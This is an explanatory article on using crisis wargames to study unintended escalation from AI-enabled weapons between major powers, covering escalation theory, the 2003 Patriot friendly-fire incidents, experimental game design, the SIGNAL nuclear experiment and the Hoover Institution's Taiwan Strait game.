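# Wargaming inadvertent escalation from AI-enabled weapons between major powers

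## Unintended escalation and why it is studied with games

A crisis wargame is an exercise in which people play national leaders and decide how their state responds to a crisis. Governments have used such games since the early Cold War to think through wars they hoped to avoid. More recently, researchers have used them to study the risk that AI-enabled weapons could draw great powers into a war neither side intended. An AI-enabled weapon here means a conventional weapon in which software selects targets, decides when to fire, or both. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University, for example, has run a game about the United States, China and Taiwan since 2023. Concern about this risk draws on older ideas about how conflicts escalate, most of which come from the study of nuclear deterrence.

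### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. An increase in violence alone does not qualify. The atomic bomb on Hiroshima caused less destruction than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet American and Japanese leaders saw it as starting a new phase of the war.

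Thresholds exist in people's minds, so a state can cross one without noticing. In 1995 NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target in Bosnia simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not yet faced cruise missiles in that conflict, saw the strike as a major escalation.

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with peacetime on the lowest rung and all-out nuclear war on the highest. In 1965, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew up a famous ladder with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder is useful for ranking moves, but Morgan and colleagues find two faults in it. First, conflicts can grow in many directions, and it is not obvious whether shelling a city ranks higher or lower than gassing a military target. Second, "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas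 states do escalate unintentionally. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of climbers crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

Unintended escalation is a rise in the level of conflict that no leader sought, and it can be inadvertent or accidental. Inadvertent escalation begins when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to treat the act as crossing a line. In 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the Korean War if United Nations forces pushed into the North. China entered, and the fighting lasted two more years. Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody ordered, such as a navigation error or a weapon firing at the wrong target. On August 24, 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid helped bring on the Blitz.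 In deliberate escalation, by contrast, leaders know that a step will or may escalate the conflict and take it anyway, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

The political scientist Barry Posen made inadvertent escalation its own subject of study with *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), which examined how a conventional war in Europe might have turned nuclear. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to bomb Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. As they lost their early warning and their means of retaliation at the same time, Soviet leaders might have feared a disarming first strike and used nuclear weapons while they still could. This could have happened without any machine failing or anyone in the West wanting a nuclear war.

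A single incident can combine these mechanisms. Suppose that the air-defence software on a destroyer mistakes a rival's patrol plane for a missile and shoots it down. The destroyer's government, meaning only to protect its crews while it investigates, sends more warships to the area. The rival reads the reinforcement as preparation for an attack and fires on the new arrivals. The first shot was accidental, the reinforcement was an inadvertent escalation, and the rival's attack may well have been a deliberate one. In a wargame about such an incident, the organisers usually write the misfire into the scenario and leave the response to the players, so the game cannot show how likely a misfire is.

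The remedies also differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little against inadvertent escalation, because the leaders responsible do not realise they are escalating. Those leaders need to learn where the other side's threshold lies. Preventing accidents calls for reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and trained crews. *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that these remedies can conflict, because measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

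### How AI-enabled weapons could cause it

Much of the argument about AI concerns speed. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) compared future combat to the stock market, where trading programs act faster than any person can follow and have caused sudden crashes. The standard example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, describes markets that were nervous all day, with buyers growing scarce, when one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Arbitragers carried the shock into other markets, and disruption spread within minutes. Chilton found no single culprit, and nothing in the sequence required a program to malfunction. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, opposing weapons would react to one another and the fighting would grow before any leader could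 step in.

Financial exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that war has no comparable way to call a timeout. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has suggested building something like circuit breakers into military AI. But an exchange has authority over every trader, while a state that pauses its own weapons has no assurance that the enemy will pause too.

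The analogy is loose. Ships and missiles take time to arrive, and stocks of them run out. Scharre himself expects the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. But speed could do harm well before then. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional history of a US-China flash war in which leaders on both sides authorised a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how the fear of losing a conventional war very quickly could similarly push a government to plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or to authorise local commanders in advance to use them. Leaders short of time also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgement.

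Software can also get the target wrong. A system that learned to recognise targets from training data may fail unpredictably when it meets something the data did not contain, and an enemy has good reason to create such situations. The obvious safeguard is a human-in-the-loop setting, in which the machine proposes a target and a person must approve each firing. In an auto-fire setting, the machine both selects the target and fires. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems because people defer to machines, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted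 it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army ran into both problems with Patriot, an air and missile defence system first fielded in 1984. John Hawley, an Army psychologist whose work on the system goes back to the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is a human-in-the-loop weapon and will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. Automatic mode is auto-fire with a veto, so Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, but Patriot worked lower down, in a far more cluttered sky.

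During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate could cause friendly-fire deaths. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. Batteries received little information from other air-defence systems, and their crews had learned to trust the software.

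The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules let crews fire on such missiles in self-defence. Commanders reacted by keeping launchers on standby so that somebody would check again before a launch. That precaution contributed to the next shootdown. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the F-18.

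Scharre (2026), in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, counts both incidents as human-in-the-loop, with crews who did not understand what the system was doing, but Hawley describes the second launch as happening in automatic mode. This disagreement matters less than it might, because Hawley also concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Anyone who writes a game scenario with a "human in the loop" should therefore bear in mind that knowing who presses the button reveals very little about how much judgement that person exercises.

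Neither shootdown led to a wider conflict, because the dead belonged to the same coalition as the crews who fired. The allies could examine the records, and the Air Force withdrew permission to fire Patriot missiles, even in self-defence. A rival government whose aircraft had been shot down would have had only the wreckage and a foreign government's assurance that it was unintentional.

### What the other side sees

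When a person orders a shot, an adversary can infer something about the intentions behind it. This is harder with an AI-enabled weapon. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot observe how much autonomy a system has, and that a state would find it hard to show that a software failure was an accident. The adversary may then respond to an attack that no one decided to make. The same uncertainty could undermine attempts at restraint, because a leader who wants to signal calm by holding fire must be able to rely on the weapons not to fire.

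Posen's argument also applies to newer technology. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might track mobile missile launchers and missile submarines closely enough for conventional weapons to destroy them. A state could adopt these tools to win a conventional war and still convince its opponent that a nuclear first strike was coming. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists China, Russia and Pakistan among the states with potentially vulnerable nuclear forces. Horowitz doubts that the tracking would work, because launchers move while the strike is on its way and watching whole stretches of ocean would take an enormous number of sensors. These are good reasons to doubt that a first strike would succeed, but a government that fears one may escalate anyway.

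### The case for doubting the danger

Horowitz gives equal space to the opposing view. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and armed forces want weapons that work, so neither has much reason to field software that might start a war by itself. Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. People make mistakes too, especially when tired or angry, and good software could prevent some of them. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users overrate a technology, and to fall as their expectations come to match what it can do.

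These arguments are strongest for nuclear weapons, where one error could be catastrophic. They are weaker for ships' defences against incoming missiles, which armed forces automated decades ago because people could not react in time.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, raises a broader objection based on history. It argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is strong evidence against the idea that a malfunction could start a war without further human decisions, but weaker evidence against inadvertent escalation, in which leaders authorise every step and misjudge how the other side will respond. China's entry into the Korean War fits that description. The dispute is therefore largely about what leaders do in the hours and days after an incident, when some of them may have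 bad information.

Warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes since the 1980s, though crews have seldom used them in combat. Militaries in 2026 also use AI to help commanders make decisions. But most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front in Ukraine were still under remote control when Scharre spoke to Rodriguez in late 2025.

### Why researchers turn to games

The historical record cannot settle the matter. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, points out that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that no two nuclear powers have fought an AI-enabled war. Qualitative studies of low-level conflict between nuclear powers draw heavily on the United States and the Soviet Union, and on India and Pakistan. Statistical forecasts mostly concern civil wars and depend on past data, which is little help with a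 new kind of weapon. Johnson instead writes two fictional scenarios in which a fight over Taiwan ends in nuclear use. Fiction can show that a path to war is conceivable, but its author makes every decision for both sides.

A wargame gives those decisions to people who do not know the outcome. *Dangerous Thresholds*, though not about games, offers a further reason to do this. A government's threshold is often undecided rather than secret, and remains so until the event occurs. Even after decades of study, American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own leaders would react to the destruction of US satellites. If so, no archive holds the answer, and the nearest substitute is to put people in the leaders' position and observe their choices. How far those choices carry over to real leaders is uncertain in every game.

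Most crisis wargames have the same basic parts. The organisers assign players roles, such as defence minister or head of intelligence, and together the players advise or act as the head of government. A control group runs the game and plays everyone else. The scenario, usually a written or filmed briefing, describes what has happened, what forces the players have and what their weapons can do. In each move, the team receives new information, discusses it under a time limit and records a decision, often by choosing from a list of actions and writing down its reasons. The control group then introduces the next development, which may depend on the team's choice or follow a script. Some organisers repeat the game with many teams and vary one fact at random.

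After the game, players explain in a debrief what they were trying to do, what they thought the other side would do, and whether they believed the scenario. Only their account of what they expected can distinguish deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation. For example, a team that sends warships forward to frighten an opponent may tick the same box on the decision form as a team that sends them to reassure its own sailors.

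## Choosing the kind of game

The claim that AI-enabled weapons cause escalation is too broad for any single game to test. It contains three questions. Will leaders let the machine fire without human approval? Will the machine make a mistake? And how will each side respond if it does? For accidental escalation, the answers multiply:

*P*(escalation) = *P*(leaders delegate) × *P*(machine errs, if they delegate) × *P*(a side escalates, if the machine errs)

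As an invented example, suppose 60% of governments would switch to auto-fire in a crisis and 40% would escalate after a misfire. The overall risk per crisis is 2.4% if the weapon hits a wrong target in one crisis out of ten, but 0.024% if it does so in one out of a thousand. The risk differs a hundredfold even though the leaders behave the same way in both cases.

A game with human players can help to estimate the first and third terms, which depend on human decisions, but not the second, the weapon's error rate. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), describe wargaming as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions", and a weapon's error rate is not a fact about human cognition. Evidence about it comes from engineering tests, field exercises and records of real use, such as those on the Patriot shootdowns. Any guesses players make about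 the error rate may affect whether they delegate, but are evidence only about the players.

The third question concerns both governments. The one whose weapon fired must decide whether to admit the mistake, switch the weapon off or send reinforcements, and the one that lost a ship must decide whether to believe the explanation. If every team in a game plays the side that fired, the results won't show how the side that was hit might respond. The multiplication also leaves out inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon works as intended but the other side treats its deployment as a threat. A designer would need a different scenario to study that.

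After picking a question, the designer has to turn it into a hypothesis that the results could contradict. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) puts this early in a nine-step process for building a game. The designer states what will vary between teams and what the game will measure before building a prototype. After testing the prototype, the designer may go back and change the rules or even the scope of the study. For the third question, a hypothesis might be that teams will order a retaliatory strike less often when told that an auto-fire weapon sank their destroyer than when told that an officer approved the shot.

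### Three kinds of game

Designers can choose among three broad forms, which differ in what they can show and in how they tend to go wrong.

| Kind of game | What it yields | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off tabletop exercise: one group of experts works through one scenario | Options, worries and information needs that the organisers had not foreseen | Lowest, though it takes up senior people's time | Readers treat one outcome as a forecast |
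| Repeated analytic game: many groups play the same scenario | How often groups choose each response, and their reasons | Many sessions, with standard materials and record-keeping | Organisers alter the scenario between sessions, so nobody can pool the results |
| Experimental wargame: many groups play, and one fact varies at random | Whether that fact changes what groups do | Highest, because every version of the scenario needs enough teams | Too few teams, or a scenario too thin for players to care about |

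Most defence wargames resemble tabletop exercises, such as the one the International Institute for Strategic Studies ran on an AI arms race. Such an exercise is a sensible first step when nobody yet knows what leaders would want to ask about an autonomous weapon, but it cannot show cause and effect because there is nothing to compare it with. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) gives the example of software that advises commanders on nuclear decisions. If players have the software and escalate, the game does not show that the software caused the escalation. Testing that requires other players to face the same crisis without the software.

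The control group can also distort the result. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that control group members often work under time pressure and out of sight when they decide what the players' orders achieved, and that they sometimes steer the game toward the outcome they want. An instructor who wants students to leave with a healthy fear of nuclear war may influence the outcome for that purpose, which is reasonable in a classroom but misleading in a study. Worse, according to PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, organisations have changed the rules of games to influence outcomes and leaked the results when it suited them.

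Repeating the game removes some of these problems. If 30 groups face the same misfire and 20 of them hold fire, one forceful chairperson is unlikely to explain the restraint. But a designer who runs only one version of the scenario still cannot tell whether the groups held fire because a machine was responsible, because few sailors died or because the briefing mentioned a hotline. Readers can miss this limit because the terms are used inconsistently. Goldblum and Reddie use "analytical" and "experimental" interchangeably, but many games that their organisers call analytic have no comparison group.

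In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, make a similar complaint. They found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They attribute this largely to limited money and time, since a few dozen games with human players can take months. They also note that games, contrary to reality, give players a strong bias toward action. Repeating the game does not remove that bias, because it affects every session.

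### One team or two

Each team plays against either an opponent whose behaviour the designer has scripted (a one-sided game) or another team (a two-sided game). The choice affects how much the game costs, how many observations it produces and which kinds of escalation it can reveal.

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) compares examples of two kinds of game. One is the International Crisis Wargame, which *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) uses to develop the experimental method. Players form a national security cabinet and respond to a crisis over three hours. The adversary follows a script, and nothing a team does in the first round changes the second. In the other game, Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China in a conflict over Taiwan. They use cards that describe cyber capabilities, and an umpire rolls dice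 to decide the outcomes.

In a one-sided game, every team receives the same scripted provocation at the same moment, so a difference between teams cannot come from one of them having met a more aggressive opponent. A one-sided game also needs fewer teams. Forty teams produce 40 observations, compared with only 20 in a two-sided game, where each pair shares a history. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, chose a one-sided game partly because it was simpler to organise, and accepted that it would lose the realism of forces reacting to each other.

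That loss can be serious for the study of unintended escalation. A flash war or a slow spiral consists of reactions to reactions, and a script contains only the reactions its author imagined. Reddie and colleagues add that players may stop caring when their decisions have no consequences. They describe a trilemma in which a game's analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement compete. In their view, the International Crisis Wargame favours analysis, while Island Intercept favours engagement, at the risk that players act out their own caricatures of Washington and Beijing.

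A one-sided game is enough to learn how a government first responds to a misfire. To learn whether the crisis then escalates out of control, a designer needs live opponents or some substitute for them. One compromise is to record each team's first decision before any contact with the other side, then let the teams interact. The designer can then compare first decisions that the other side hasn't influenced, and use the later rounds to see how a spiral might develop. Another compromise is to run two sets of one-sided games and give the second set of teams the moves that the first set made. If the first teams meant to reassure and the second teams interpreted their moves as preparations for an attack, the designer has found inadvertent escalation without scripting it.

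### How an experimental wargame works

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues made the case for experimental wargames in *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018). They argued that cheap game-development software and cloud computing had made it possible to collect and statistically analyse data from very large numbers of human players. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022), by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, lists the principles such a game should follow, most of which come from laboratory experiments.

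The most important is random assignment. Suppose that a designer runs the auto-fire version of a scenario at a naval college and the human-in-the-loop version at a university. Any difference in the results might reflect the weapon or the players. If the designer instead draws lots to decide which team gets which version, cautious and aggressive teams are equally likely to end up in either group, and their differences tend to cancel out as the number of teams grows. The estimated effect of the treatment is then a simple subtraction:

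effect = share of treatment teams that escalate − share of control teams that escalate

If 8 of 20 teams strike back after an auto-fire incident and 14 of 20 do so after an officer approved the shot, the estimated effect of auto-fire is to reduce retaliation by 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%.

The subtraction is meaningful only if nothing else differs between the groups. The script must therefore fix the briefings, the order of events, the time limits and, as far as possible, the answers to players' questions. If the auto-fire briefing also mentions more casualties, the designer cannot separate the effect of auto-fire from the effect of the casualties. Letchford and colleagues add that players should have options that would count against the hypothesis as well as for it, and that experimenters should have as little contact with players as possible, to avoid revealing what they hope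 to find. They also recommend recording decisions in a form that needs little interpretation.

When players decide as a team, each team counts as one observation because its members influence one another. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams in a game about the shooting down of an aircraft with or without a crew. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged that seven observations were too few for statistical analysis, so the notes that assistants took on each discussion were an essential part of the evidence.

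Scholars disagree about how much such an experiment can predict. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that the strength of wargames is ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in the game resembles behaviour in real life. A game immerses players more deeply than a survey does, makes them argue with one another and confronts them with the results of their choices. Even so, they recommend games more for explaining outcomes than for predicting them. Tecott, who reviewed the article, thinks this undersells the method, because a repeated experiment that shows one factor tends to cause a certain response should also improve probabilistic predictions about that response.

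Tecott's point is stronger for differences between groups than for absolute levels. Players who risk nothing may strike more readily than real leaders would, which makes the 40% and 70% in the example poor forecasts. But the same boldness affects both groups, so the gap between them is more likely to hold outside the game. It might not hold if, for instance, real leaders were so cautious that hardly any would strike in either case.

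### The SIGNAL experiment

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, applied these principles on a much larger scale. A team from Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions built it to find out whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. These weapons have limited effects, such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Some strategists believe they strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is more credible, while others fear that leaders will be more willing to use them.

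Three players lead invented countries called Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, the players compete for points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In each round they place tokens and face-down cards that hint at what they might do, choose which of the prepared actions to carry out, and then collect income. They may trade, form alliances, bluff and break promises. Fixed rules settle every outcome, so there is no control group to steer the game.

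The team made a board version and an online version. Players around a table form closer relationships, but note-takers miss some of what they say. The online version logs every move and chat message, and its players do not know who the others are. Its main difficulty was getting three players online at the same time. Whetzel and colleagues report that many players complained of waiting several minutes for a game, even though thousands had registered, and that staff took turns logging in to fill empty seats. Most of the recorded games came from paid participants, though about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public.

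In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. In the 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disabled whatever was on one hexagon. Reddie and Goldblum measured whether anyone used a nuclear weapon of any kind.

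The tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from odds about a third lower to odds more than half higher, so the result does not rule out an effect in either direction. Players knew which round was the last and could attack in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, the increase was 24%, still not statistically significant.

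Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of the games in both groups, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945. That is a good reason not to treat SIGNAL as a forecast of how often crises turn nuclear, whether or not the comparison between the groups is valid.

The article also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong unit of analysis. When Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use by player instead of by game, they got the same estimate with a much smaller margin of error. The fit statistic also doubled, as one would expect if they had entered each game's outcome twice, once for Green and once for Purple. That would make the result look more precise without adding any information.

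### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum then put the question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state through three episodes: an adversary planned a military base in a nearby country, an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and the crisis grew into a nuclear threat. Some respondents and their adversary had only high-yield weapons, and others also had tailored weapons.

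This time the effect was large and statistically significant. The published coefficients imply that about 33% of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, against about 64% of those who also had tailored weapons. (The main coefficient is 1.136 in the article's text but 1.316 in its table. The table's figure fits the other published numbers.) Respondents with tailored weapons were less likely to recommend the high-yield ones, which suggests they saw the smaller weapons as a substitute. The game results pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

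Part of the gap between the survey and game results probably comes from the form of the questions. Survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked without giving anything up, whereas players in the game had to spend a token to prepare a weapon, and two other players could respond if they used it. Respondents with tailored weapons also had more nuclear options on their list, and a longer list makes it more likely that someone will pick at least one. Respondents' rankings give some support to this explanation. The effect of tailored weapons shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only the top five recommendations, shrank again for the top three, and was no longer statistically significant for the top choice alone.

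The game and the survey also differed in length, number of players and goals, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered or which method is closer to real life. Goldblum and Reddie have summarised the project as giving some support to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, but the significant evidence for that came from the survey. Studies of AI-enabled weapons are likely to be just as sensitive to format. People may delegate far more often in a questionnaire, where choosing "switch to auto-fire" has no consequences, than in a game where they have to deal with the weapon's mistakes.

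### Whether the players must be experts

SIGNAL's players came from the public, a Berkeley laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Before the results appeared, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected to the plan for games on this scale. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, published in *Science*, they questioned whether researchers can learn about national security decisions from people who have never been involved in one. Recruiting more players does not answer this objection, because it reduces random error but not any systematic difference between the players and the leaders they stand in for.

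The SIGNAL researchers have answered in two ways. Letchford and colleagues limit their claim, presenting SIGNAL as a complement to expert games and accepting that it lacks those games' contact with professional policymakers. Reddie and Goldblum checked whether games with more players who had a degree, national security work experience or knowledge of nuclear issues turned out differently, and found only negligible differences. They also cite research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and the public.

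The empirical answer is only partly convincing, because working in national security is very different from serving in a cabinet, and the margins of error are wide enough to hide a sizeable difference. The more detailed results did show some differences. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use in a game by about 40%. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were less likely to use nuclear weapons first, though the evidence was weaker. Reddie and colleagues declined to settle the question in *Wargames as Data*, and Reddie (2024) still listed it as open in lecture slides.

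Whether a game about AI-enabled weapons needs expert players probably depends on what it is meant to study. People without military training may feel much the same anger as experts at the death of their own sailors, so students could be reasonable stand-ins in a first study of how people respond to a misfire. The decision to delegate, however, draws on knowledge of what a ship's crew can handle, who will answer for a mistake and how similar systems have failed before, and someone recruited online for an hour has little of that knowledge. A designer with access to only a few former officials could test the scenario on students and save the officials for the delegation decision. With a larger budget, the designer could run the same script with both groups and measure the difference.

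## Writing the crisis and the weapon: the Taiwan Strait game

The Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game began as a one-sided experimental wargame in which every team plays the United States, while China follows a script. The archive record (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*) dates the game from August 8, 2023 to November 19, 2024 and lists players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the script and an analysis of 48 teams and 214 players. The players' briefing slides (Hoover Institution, *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, 2023) are also public, so anyone can go through the game as a player would.

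Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Hoover, had used a similar design before. The sessions recorded in her *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* also had two moves and outcomes fixed in advance. They tested how cyber weaknesses in nuclear forces and the structure of early-warning networks affect nuclear stability.

### The crisis

The scenario is set in 2026, three years after the first players took part. In April, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence identification zone. In May, the United States announces that it will send the island advanced missiles, artillery and command systems. American defence analysts warn that integrating them into Taiwan's forces will require up to 1,000 US advisers and trainers on the island. In June, China's forces hold exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. The aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan*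 and its escorts sail from Japan towards the strait, and a second carrier group sets out from San Diego. Chinese warships, coast guard vessels and maritime militia (civilian boats, many of them fishing boats, whose crews work with the navy) shadow the *Reagan* group.

The Chinese coast guard then orders the Americans to leave. Militia boats come close enough to risk collisions, and Chinese fighters repeatedly lock their missile systems on to American ships and aircraft. When a US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the militia crowd it. They fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing security personnel to the ship, but hit nobody, and the American commander decides not to shoot back.

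The scenario deliberately stops at a point where shots have been fired, so doing nothing feels risky, but nobody has died and every peaceful option remains open. The militia also make it possible for the weapon to misidentify a threat, since a small boat that comes too close might be attacking, harassing or fishing.

Players learn from one line of the scenario that the ships' existing crewed defences cannot respond quickly enough to the growing threats from the air and sea. With that line, the organisers largely settle in advance whether a navy needs automation in such a crisis, a question that a team of experts might usefully have debated.

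### The players and the president's priorities

Each team plays the deputies committee of the National Security Council, a group of officials just below cabinet rank who advise the president. The deputy national security adviser chairs it. The other members are the deputy secretaries of defense and state, the deputy director of national intelligence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Teams averaged between four and five people for these six roles, so some teams must have left roles unfilled or given one player more than one. A team with nobody playing the State Department role may well talk less about diplomacy.

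Before the game, players answered a short survey about China's role in the world and advanced technology in military affairs, according to a Hoover Institution notice for the August 9, 2023 session. Researchers can use the answers to check whether the groups they compare started with similar views, but the questions also hint at what the study is about.

The president gives the deputies three priorities, in this order:

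1. Protect the lives of American service members.
2. Minimise damage to the ships of the carrier group.
3. Avoid escalating the crisis with China.

Without such a list, each team would supply its own goals, and the researchers could not tell a difference in judgement from a difference in aims. But the order of the list matters, because a better defensive weapon directly serves the first two priorities, so a team that takes the ranking literally should accept some risk of escalation to get it. A designer could measure this effect by giving some teams the list in a different order, or no list at all. Lamparth and colleagues removed the priorities only in games played by language models, so the human games cannot show how much the list influenced the players.

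The deputies plan for one week and work with the forces already in the region. They may ask for more, but the organisers warn them not to assume that help will come.

### The weapon as players saw it

The new technology is an AI-enabled self-defence system that links all the ships' defences into one network. It ranks targets, distinguishes friend from foe and works out how best to engage. It has passed every required test, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The system can run with a human in the loop or on auto-fire, which raises its "combat effectiveness" by 25–30% because it engages targets faster. It also needs less maintenance and fewer people, and it makes the ammunition last longer. The carrier group's commander has asked for permission to use it, which only the president can give.

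Nearly every line of this description is a reason to say yes. The only reservation is the lack of experience in a crisis, which players read about just after learning that the crews are overworked. They do not learn what the operator sees on the screen, how quickly somebody could switch the system off or, especially important, how long human approval takes. If approval takes two seconds, keeping a human in the loop has little downside against a slow boat, but if it takes 30, the human may be too slow to help against a missile.

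"Combat effectiveness" also needs a definition. A 25–30% gain could save many lives if the term means the share of incoming missiles destroyed, but if it means targets engaged per minute, a system could score higher by shooting at more harmless boats.

The briefing's favourable wording may influence teams to choose auto-fire, which makes that choice harder to interpret. If they refuse it anyway, their reluctance is more convincing. A fairer briefing would list a drawback beside each benefit, such as auto-fire's false-alarm rate beside its gain in effectiveness.

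### Seven orders

In move one, each team describes the outcome it wants in its own words and then ticks as many of these orders as it likes:

- Fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group, using any weapon the commander thinks appropriate.
- Hold fire unless fired upon.
- Hold fire without the president's approval.
- Put the automated defences on auto-fire: the AI chooses the target and decides when to fire.
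- Put the automated defences on manual firing control: the AI chooses the target and a human decides whether to fire.
- Let humans choose the target and decide whether to fire.
- Hold fire at all costs.

The list combines the question of when the ships may shoot with the question of whether people or software decide. A team could reasonably tick both "hold fire unless fired upon" and auto-fire, but it is unclear whether the weapon would then wait for a Chinese shot. The militia have already fired at a helicopter, so some players may think the Chinese have met the condition. A team can also tick both auto-fire and "hold fire without approval from President", and the researchers would then have to guess which order it meant to take precedence. Asking two separate questions and allowing one answer to each would prevent this.

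The game leaves out some sensible choices. No order clearly keeps the new system switched off. Lamparth and colleagues treat full human control as a decision not to use the AI weapon, but a player could read it as a third setting of the same system. A team also cannot allow automatic fire against missiles while requiring human approval for shots at boats, even though that would meet much of the commander's need for speed without letting software decide whether to fire on fishing crews. Teams cannot order warning shots or move the carrier group further away either. Players can mention these ideas in their written answers, but a count of the boxes they ticked will not include them.

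The National Security Institute at George Mason University used a longer list of options when it adapted the Hoover scenario for a game in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones 2024) reproduces the 21 options, which range from diplomacy to a strategic nuclear strike and include "take no action" and separate orders to return fire or not. But Reddie and Goldblum's survey on nuclear weapons suggested that adding options can also change the result.

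### What varied between teams

The Hoover researchers varied three facts at random, two in move one and one in move two.

| Treatment | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (move one) | In tests, the weapon assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time | In tests, it did so 95–99% of the time |
| Training (move one) | Basic training and safety evaluation in simulations; only part of the crew has hands-on training | Extensive training and safety evaluation, including under stress much like the present crisis; the crew is well trained |
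| China's posture (move two) | China seeks greater control over the Taiwan Strait | China keeps to the status quo |

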